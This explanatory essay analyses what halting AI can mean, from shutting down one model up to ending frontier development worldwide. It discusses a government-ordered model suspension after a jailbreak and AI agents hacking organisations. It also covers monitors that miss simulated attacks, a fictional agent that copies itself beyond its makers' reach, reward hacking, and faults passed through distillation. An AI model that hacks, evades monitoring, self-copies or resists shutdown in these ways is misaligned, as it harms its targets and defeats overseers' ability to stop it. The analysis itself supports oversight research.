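# Levels of stopping AI, from one model to worldwide development

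## What "stopping AI" can mean: five levels and the dangers at stake

The claim that people can switch off a dangerous AI leaves unclear what exactly they would switch off. People often make this claim in reply to warnings about artificial intelligence, reasoning that an AI is a machine and somebody owns the building it runs in.

"Stopping AI" can mean anything from shutting down one program to ending the most advanced development in every country, and people use "off switch" just as variously. President Trump, quoted by Axios in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), pictured a single machine: "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot.'" In *Just switch it off*, Dahlgren uses switching off to mean deleting the file of numbers that makes up one AI model. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that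 favours halting the most advanced AI work, used "off-switch" more broadly in his testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca. He meant the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict the development and spread of the most powerful systems, if the political will ever exists. A company could be able to delete its own model even if no one had the broader capability Bourgon described.

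A halt is any deliberate stop, temporary or permanent, to running, releasing or developing AI. A pause is a halt that is meant to end. Knowing how an AI system is made helps explain what can be halted.

### How a model comes to exist and run

The systems at issue are general-purpose, so the same system can write code, summarise a report or plan a trip. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how developers build these systems in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. The model then learns from a huge body of text, images or sound in pretraining, the first and largest training stage. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

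Pretraining changes the strength of the connections between the model's artificial neurons. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the file containing all of them is usually called "the weights." Here, a model means one trained AI system, defined by its weights. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model.

Pretraining produces a broad but unrefined model. Developers then train it further, using methods such as reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks and penalises it for failing. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is right. This stage shapes much of the model's behaviour, including some that nobody intended.

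Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Each running copy is an instance, and a developer can run many at once. As the website If Anyone Builds It points out in *Can we just pull the plug?*, the most powerful models that people reach through a phone run in company data centres, so turning off the phone doesn't affect them. Turning off one instance doesn't affect the weights or the other instances either.

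Developers also use models in their own work before or without releasing them publicly, which is called internal deployment. A new model may be writing its developer's software or helping with research on the next model without the public knowing it exists.

Developers release models to outsiders in two main ways. They can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which they can later withdraw, or they can publish the weights for anyone to download. A model whose weights are published is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. This choice probably matters more for a halt than any other a developer makes about a finished model, because it determines whether the developer can still stop the model alone.

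### The five levels

Each level is defined by the thing that stops.

1. **A model.** The halt covers one trained system. A light version shuts down its instances, while a thorough one also removes every copy of the weights.

2. **A lineage.** This is a model together with the models derived from it through its weights, its outputs or its research work. A developer can take the weights and train them further. It can also train a new model on an old one's answers, a method called distillation: Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its large R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones. And an old model can help with the research from which a new one comes.

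3. **A developer's training program.** All the work by which one company produces new models stops, from first training to tests and internal use. A new model counts even if it owes nothing to the one that caused the trouble.

4. **An industry in one country or bloc.** Every developer under one set of laws stops, including those whose own models have done nothing wrong.

5. **Frontier development worldwide.** Frontier development is work on general-purpose models as capable as the best in existence, or more so. At this level it stops in every country, government projects included.

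A national government can stop AI at the level of a single model, so the level does not depend on who gives the order. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed American legislation in November 2026 that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Under such a ban, the developer's rivals and its own next project could carry on as before.

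### Which activity, and for how long

Each level defines what the halt covers, but not which activity stops: running models, releasing them, training them, or doing the research that leads to better ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) similarly distinguishes between governments' capacity to restrict training, later training of an existing model, and inference (running a trained model). These restrictions need different tools. A limit on the computing power used for training, for example, does little about a model that already exists.

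In autumn 2026, Anthropic delayed or suspended four separate activities, which shows how narrowly a single company can target a halt. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and set a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve its successors, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, adds that the company had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the release of new frontier models to the public. Smaller-scale research inside the company continued, as UA.News notes, and none of the four measures removed a model that customers were already using.

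The length of a halt is a separate choice. Anthropic's research wait lasts two weeks, and its pretraining delay lasts at least six. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for a worldwide moratorium "potentially lasting decades". The length can also depend partly on a condition. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if progress on safety and security fell short by January.

A slowdown is different from a halt, though short halts can cause one. Anthropic's 14-day wait completely stops one use of one model but only slightly slows the whole training program.

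In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable, yet he announces the pretraining delay in the same essay. These positions can look contradictory, but they concern different levels of stopping. His main reason for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason applies to whole countries standing still while others advance, and it doesn't obviously rule out one company holding back one kind of training for six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with him about the broader pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer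 than the American lead over China.

### Seven dangers

AI poses at least seven different dangers. They do not all have the same source, so the smallest halt that removes one will not always remove the others.

1. **Harm by a model now running.** In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, with the help of stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the platform's servers. The account comes from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which lists several such cases.

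2. **The same model in other hands.** A thief who had copied the weights could go on running a model after its developer had shut down every instance. Anthropic took the possibility seriously enough to set up new computing systems to protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. With open weights there is no need for a thief.

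3. **Successors that inherit its fault.** The best-documented example is a comic one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, brought up goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often from one generation to the next. OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged the habit, but GPT-5.5 still had it, because training had begun before anyone found the cause, as The Decoder explains in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A habit of deceiving its users could conceivably travel the same way, and it would be harder to spot than a goblin.

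4. **New models with fresh faults from the same developer.** Suppose a company retires a bad model and everything derived from it, then trains a new one from scratch, and the new one learns to cheat on its tests. Real cases are seldom so clean. On September 28, two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and KTVU reports that unauthorized behavior was part of the problem. The number 6.1 suggests a close relative of an earlier model, so some of that fault may have been inherited.

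5. **Comparable models from domestic rivals.** OpenAI was not alone that summer. Anthropic disclosed that its systems had hacked three organizations, Meta that its Muse model had hacked another company, and Google that Gemini had got into three companies in May. All of this happened in or around cybersecurity tests. Switching off OpenAI's agents would have prevented none of it.

6. **Comparable models from abroad or from secret projects.** American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in Amodei's estimate, which StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the leaders stop for longer than that, developers elsewhere may well reach the same point. Secret work is harder to judge. Barnett warns that states may refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified research programs, and the refusal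 is a problem even if there is nothing inside, because rivals cannot tell.

7. **Competitive pressure to cut corners on safety.** Amodei had himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next, and Anthropic adopted 14. UNN puts the gap down to investors and the fear of falling behind. That is the agency's reading, and Amodei says the wait may grow, but it is easy to see how a company that waited 90 days alone would pay for it.

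The seventh danger is a pressure on developers that makes the other six more likely.

Whether a halt at level five also covers the levels below it depends on the activity being halted. The regime that Barnett describes would prohibit training above a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of calculation that goes into a model. The ban would apply across countries, with international checks, but people could keep running existing AI systems, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. A worldwide ban like this could leave every existing model running and the first two dangers unchanged. If the assumption turned out to be wrong, governments would also need controls on running models, which would have to cover the small clusters that can run a finished model as well as the enormous ones that train it.

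## Halting one model

To stop one model thoroughly, a developer has to find every running instance and cut off access for the public and business partners. It also has to stop its own staff from using the model and shut down any versions that it or its customers have trained further. Finally, it must either lock away or delete the weights.

### From the first instance to the last copy

In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, Steve Newman works through what it would take to find the running instances of a model. He imagines an engineer at OpenAI discovering that GPT-4 is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. Turning off ChatGPT would close only one route to the model, because other companies' software reached GPT-4 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use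 another. OpenAI had separate APIs for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and a third was coming for fine-tuned variants, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. With data centres around the world, there might be dozens of separate systems to turn off.

Microsoft also ran GPT-4 through its own APIs, so the engineer would need Microsoft to act too. Newman adds that both companies probably had more copies running in experimental services, perhaps without a complete list of them. Missing one copy would have left the model running. OpenAI has since dealt with part of this problem. According to The Indian Express, it said in November 2026 that it can stop an internal research job within 35 seconds, though only on its own machines.

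Fine-tuned variants need separate attention because each has its own slightly altered weights and can keep running after the original has stopped. Strictly speaking, a variant already belongs to the model's lineage. But if it keeps running, something very close to the original is still in use under another name, so it makes little sense to call the model stopped.

Locking a model's weights away and deleting them both have drawbacks. Deletion is permanent if the backups are deleted too, but it destroys the evidence needed to examine the fault and wastes the money spent on training. Locking the weights away avoids both losses, but a thief could steal them or an employee could switch the model back on by mistake.

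In 2016, Microsoft accidentally restarted a chatbot it had shut down. Users had quickly manipulated the bot, an experimental Twitter account called Tay, into posting objectionable remarks, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after its release. A week later, on March 30, the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. The bot posted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again, and the incident caused only some annoyance. A single mistake could bring Tay back, without any deliberate effort by people or the bot, because Microsoft had kept a working copy that could still reach Twitter.

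### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw a leading model for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Both went offline three days later.

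Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the order in a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

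The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios. In his letter, Lutnick cited a broader risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

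The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Under either account, officials first asked for the model's removal, and it stayed up until a legal order arrived.

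The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model the company tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents.

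An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's comparison only partly addresses this, because it covers what one bypass got Fable to do, while the official was worried about everything the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed more completely. Nobody had shown such a failure by the time the suspension ended.

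The shutdown applied to only two models. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and the order did not cover its rivals' models. The weights of the two suspended models evidently survived, because Anthropic restored access the day after the government lifted the controls. The company said it had removed access for "all users", but it did not say whether its American employees could still use the models in its own work. The only part of a complete shutdown that the suspension clearly accomplished was closing public and partner access.

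Access also came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Newman's engineer would have faced the same arrangement when trying to halt a model, with several companies each controlling separate access to it.

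By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. It now also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Lutnick's stated reason for lifting the ban was that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

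Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the authority to stop Fable. He relied on a power in a 2018 export-control law that his department had never used before, and experts told Reuters that export rules do not control remote access to a model. A customer abroad sends questions and receives answers, while the weights stay where they are. This also helps explain why the shutdown was so quick. Because Fable's users did not have the model itself, Anthropic could cut them all off in one evening.

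### Why a working button may go unpressed

Newman worries mainly about the people in charge of the shutdown button. Shutting down a model hurts particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, who know exactly what they are losing. Everyone else benefits by escaping an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. Newman wrote shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back under pressure. He saw this as a case of the button being pressed and then unpressed.

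Halting a model can put very large sums at stake. When the order came, Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan describe the export controls as an existential threat to the company. A publicly listed developer would have to make the same decision while its share price was changing minute by minute.

Customers add to the pressure because many of them build a model into their own products. Their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents may call it without any employee choosing to. Fable had been out for only three days, but after the Fable order, The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check aliases (alternative names for a model), routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still led to the suspended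 models. Newman thinks shutting down an AI deeply integrated into the world economy might have an impact similar to shutting off the internet.

Evidence is usually uncertain when it would be most useful. Newman compares the decision whether to halt a model to NASA's choice in January 1986 to launch the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather, despite explicit warnings. The shuttle exploded, and all aboard died. If NASA had delayed, there would have been no explosion to show that the danger was real, and the officials responsible might have looked timid. People can also put off such a decision one reasonable step at a time. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have meant a long delay. By the time the forecast became clear, it was too late to move the rocket.

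Anthropic's resistance to withdrawing Fable only partly fits this account. The company had a great deal to lose, as Newman would predict, but it also had a serious argument about the evidence, and that argument may have been right. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping a model running because the evidence against it is weak or because the revenue is good.

One reader of Newman's essay objected that switching off an AI would work if the people doing it had a real reason, and argued that pressure built up at OpenAI because the board never gave one. The Fable case suggests that agreement about the reason isn't always necessary. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, yet the models stayed off for more than two weeks. Lutnick could threaten prosecution, and he lost no revenue from the shutdown.

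That supports Newman's advice to give the decision to an independent body, probably in government. He compares this body to the range safety officer who decides whether to destroy a failed rocket after launch. He also wants clear criteria and regular rehearsals. The events of June 2026 set a poor example. The government had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its AI, though Sacks denied any connection. It also gave the company no written account of the technical evidence. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

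Another problem with the lack of agreed criteria is that an order to halt one model can rest on a reason that applies to nearly all of them. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if every company had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, because it suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant. Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A government could cite such a score when ordering a shutdown, but the score would be less useful for a model that misbehaves without being jailbroken.

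### What makes a system hard to unplug

Some AI systems are hard to shut down even when the people in charge agree to do it. When officials at Britain's Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut whether they could just unplug a dangerous AI, he answered with six properties that make this difficult, which he sets out in *Can't we just unplug it?* He stresses that enough of any one of them makes a system hard to unplug. Today's AI services already have some of these properties, though not always in the form he feared.

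**Rapid gains in power** can leave people too little time to react, even if they have access to the off switch. The usual example is an AI that helps improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was slow enough that people would have had time to act if they had known what was happening. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents got in.

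**Imperceptibility** was the bigger problem in that case. People may fail to notice that a system is becoming powerful, or may notice its power but miss its harmful aims. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The test shows that a developer can have the means to shut a model down without knowing when to use it. Anthropic designed these attacks specially for the test, so the figures don't show how often ordinary misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

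Software engineers deliberately make their systems robust. They try to avoid any single point of failure, and Sourbut notes that they even plan for somebody unplugging some of their machines. This is one reason large AI services run across many computers. This protects a service against a broken machine or a power cut, but much less against an operator who controls all the machines and wants the service off. Fable, for example, went down within five hours of Lutnick's letter.

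**Dependence** is plainly present, as customers who had built Fable into their software found out. Sourbut points out that everyone who would suffer from a shutdown has some reason to fight it, so it is unclear who "we" are when people say "we can unplug it". He expects emotional attachment to matter perhaps as much as money. People who come to treat an AI as a friend or partner may oppose its shutdown even if they would lose no income.

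**Defence** covers anything that could deter or defeat a shutdown attempt, from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal protection. In the Fable case, all of the defence came from people. Anthropic argued publicly against the order, its supporters wrote to the government, and legal experts asked whether the order could survive a First Amendment challenge, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A capable system might also have an incentive to resist, since it will often do better at its task if nobody can turn it off. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

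**Expansion** means growth or copying, which can be hard to notice at first and then very fast. AI models are software, so they are already easy to copy, and people can copy them without any initiative from the model. Sourbut particularly emphasizes expansion because it often brings the other properties with it. For example, a model with many copies in many places is more robust and harder to keep track of.

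### When the weights leave the developer

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from just one customer. Some weeks before the Fable order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. If the customer had held the weights on its own computers, Anthropic could only have asked it to stop using the model.

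Publishing the weights puts every user in that position. An open-weight model would stop only if all the people and companies running it stopped. A government could forbid its use and order cloud companies and download sites to remove it. But inspectors could easily overlook copies running on small clusters, and the ban wouldn't apply abroad, so other states would have to pass and enforce their own. In the United States, the free-speech objection to the Fable order might be stronger against a ban on published weights, because the developer has actually published something.

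Just one organisation may hold the stolen weights, but it has every reason to hide them. The developer may not know about the theft. If it does, shutting down its own instances could make matters worse for a while. Suppose a thief had taken Mythos, which organisations were using to find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. Withdrawing it would deprive the defenders of the tool while the thief still had it. It might be better to keep the model running for trusted users while police and intelligence services searched for the stolen copy, which the developer could not do alone.

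A model could also reach outside computers without a human thief, if an AI system copied it there. Newman ends his essay with a short story about an AI agent called Ta. Its makers find it running on servers they never assigned to it, but thousands of businesses rely on Ta, and the board asks for another 24 hours of investigation. By the time the board agrees to shut everything down, Ta has moved beyond the company's control. All the major American cloud companies join the search, but Ta spreads to some foreign providers that have not yet joined. The story is fiction and gives no reason to think such an escape is likely, but it shows how stopping a model could go from needing only its maker's decision to needing the decisions of many organisations.

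Sourbut writes that the main way to halt something that spreads is to remove or protect the resources it uses, but a very large number of networked computers could in principle serve as resources for an AI. Licensing and monitoring computing power might help, but he thinks this would probably be "too little too late" once a self-copying system was at large, so the measures would have to be in place beforehand.

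In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. Withholding the authorisation would stop a model on those chips, whoever had the weights. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip contained the mechanism. Chips already in use without it could still run the model.

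### The dangers that end, and who must act

Shutting down one model completely ends the harm its running instances are doing. It also removes the danger of someone else running the model, but only if no copy has left the developer's control and the developer secures or deletes the copies it still has.

Halting one model leaves the other five dangers in place. A successor may already have inherited the model's fault, and the same developer can train a new model with a different one. Domestic rivals keep their models, as OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 during the Fable suspension, and an order to Anthropic had no effect on Kimi K2.7 in China. Competitive pressure remains and may even grow, because a company that has lost its best product has a reason to hurry the next one. But the threat of another suspension could make the company more careful, and Anthropic did promise the government earlier access to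 future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

While only the developer and its partners have a model's weights, halting it requires the developer to stop its own instances and any partner that runs the model separately to do the same. If the developer refuses, someone with legal authority over it has to order it to stop. Once unknown people have copies, stopping the model depends on those people, the companies whose computers they use, and the governments of every country where those computers are located.

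## Halting a model's lineage

A developer can delete every copy of a faulty model and still find the fault in the next one, because developers usually reuse weights, answers, practice tasks and code from earlier models. Any of these can pass on the fault. To halt a lineage, a developer has to find out which of them did and stop using them.

### How a fault gets into the next model

Models in a lineage can pass on flaws most directly through their weights. A developer can train the same pretrained base model many times to make different products or successive versions. If the base learned in pretraining to tell people what they want to hear, every version would start with that tendency, and later training might only hide it. In that case, the developer would have to discard the base and pay to pretrain a new one.

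A fault that first appeared in later training is easier to remove. The developer can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and discard only the training that came afterwards. But the developer has to know when the fault began, and tests that missed it in the finished model probably missed it in the checkpoints too.

Distillation, which trains a new model on an old model's answers, can pass on a fault. In that case, the developer has to stop collecting those answers, remove the ones already in its training data, and discard or retrain every model that learned from them. Finding all the answers may be difficult because people post them on the web, where a developer can unintentionally collect them in its next round of data collection.

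Reused data and reward tasks can give two models the same fault even if neither influenced the other. If a model in reinforcement learning can fool the program that checks its code, it earns a reward for cheating, and the next model to train on that task can learn the same trick. The developer has to repair or drop the task and then retrain the models that used it. As OpenAI's goblin problem showed, the repair has to come before the next model starts training.

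Finally, an old model can help make the new one. It might write the training code, invent practice tasks or grade the new model's answers. If it grades confident nonsense too highly, the new model will learn to produce more of it. A model with harmful aims might cause similar damage on purpose. Taking the model out of research prevents further damage, but its code and grades stay in use until people check or replace them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more if those systems could fully build their own successors.

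### Subliminal learning

If a developer deletes only the answers that show a fault, a model trained on the rest may still pick up the fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, GPT-4.1 nano, on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

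The researchers also tried this with a teacher model that had begun giving harmful answers after training on insecure computer code. They filtered its number lists again, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect generally required teacher and student to share a base model. A student trained from a different base on the same kind of numbers usually didn't pick up the trait. The mathematics helps explain why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the shared base into the owl-loving teacher. On the number lists, this change shifts the model's outputs by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small step towards copying the teacher's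 outputs moves in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that direction and *d* is the squared length of *Jd*, which is never negative. So the step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and it will usually move the student some way towards that change, including the love of owls. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

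Schrodi and colleagues also reported the effect in 2025 in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which also describes a student model that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after learning from a cat-loving teacher. The paper's title implies that the effect depends on LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. If so, a company that retrains all of a successor's weights has less reason to worry about hidden signals than people who adapt open models on modest hardware, who often use LoRA because it needs less computing power. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open-weight models, and the results on OpenAI's models are harder to explain.

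Ordinary distillation remains risky despite the shared-base condition and the dispute over LoRA, because a student model trained on visibly dishonest answers can become dishonest whatever its base. Filtering helps with faults that people can see in the answers, but the experiments give reason to doubt that it is enough when a developer trains a successor on the outputs of a closely related model.

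### How large a lineage can become

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly people can build new models from an open one. Within about a week of its release in January 2025, users of Hugging Face had published more than 500 models derived from it, according to the platform's chief executive, Clément Delangue. People had downloaded those models 2.5 million times.

Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg conducted a much larger survey, of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They traced which models people had fine-tuned from which and found sprawling families that varied widely in size. Derived models tended to have more permissive licences than their parents, often in violation of the parent's terms. A developer that hoped to halt its model's descendants through the licence would therefore be relying on terms that many people already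 ignore.

These counts are only a rough guide to how much work a halt would take. Many derived models are compressed or repackaged copies that someone could remove in bulk. But Hugging Face lists only what people choose to publish there, and a company that fine-tunes an open model for its own staff does not need to tell anyone.

A derived model can also belong to two lineages. DeepSeek made smaller models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A serious fault in Llama could therefore have reached the Llama-based ones through the weights, and a fault in R1 could have reached any of them through the answers. Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that R1's hidden traits would probably not have transferred, because R1 had a different base model, but its visible habits could have.

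### A shelved release and a later version

A model's family is smaller and better documented when it stays inside a company, but the public sees much less of it. When OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it kept the model from its customers, but halting a release doesn't require a company to delete the weights, discard the base model or stop training new versions from it.

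OpenAI soon had another version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Around the time of Amodei's November essay, the blogger thezvi described it in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model, and judged it more intelligent but worse for many practical uses. Its number suggests that it came from the same base as GPT-6.1, but this is weak evidence because companies can number their products as they like.

If OpenAI did reuse the base model, that could have been reasonable, since GPT-6.1's unauthorised behaviour may have come from later training that the company could have done differently. Reusing the base would have been a poor decision if the behaviour came from the base itself. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which weights OpenAI started from, what training it changed and whether GPT-6.1 had helped with the work. OpenAI has released figures on its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict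 text, and suggested that these could help people follow and pace AI progress. Perplexity is a partial indicator of a base model's capability, but it can't be used to trace which products were built from that model.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

The 14-day rule that Anthropic announced on November 30 applies to one route, the use of a model in research. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* explains that the rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI and the improved system then does the same. Amodei says that models can't yet build their successors without human involvement and understanding, but may be able to soon.

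The value of the two-week wait depends on how Anthropic uses it, because a model with an undiscovered fault can begin work on its successor on the fifteenth day. If testers find the fault during the wait, the company can keep the model out of research before it writes any code that someone would later have to check. If they find nothing, the company has mostly lost a little time. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

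The 14-day wait also leaves the other routes open. The rule doesn't require Anthropic to discard a base model, remove an old model's answers from its data or repair a bad practice task, and older models can keep helping with research throughout the wait.

Amodei wants the law to impose a similar limit on every frontier developer, and he recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. This proposal falls under "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," one of the five principles for legislation in his essay.

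The difference between a 14-day wait and a 60-day one matters more when models are trained as often as Anthropic's recently have been. The company finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, or roughly one every month or two, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With a 14-day wait, each would usually be available for research well before the next was finished, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would often leave researchers using a model at least one generation behind the newest, assuming that each one counted as advancing the frontier.

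### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Those codenames became public through a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From August 12 to October 29, its researchers examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

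METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On that index, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

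Other ways of analysing the test results gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The index also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. METR also noted that its figure could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further.

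The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. This rough calculation rests on two uncertain numbers, but it suggests that a complete ban on using AI in research would slow the company far more than a two-week wait for the newest model.

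Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

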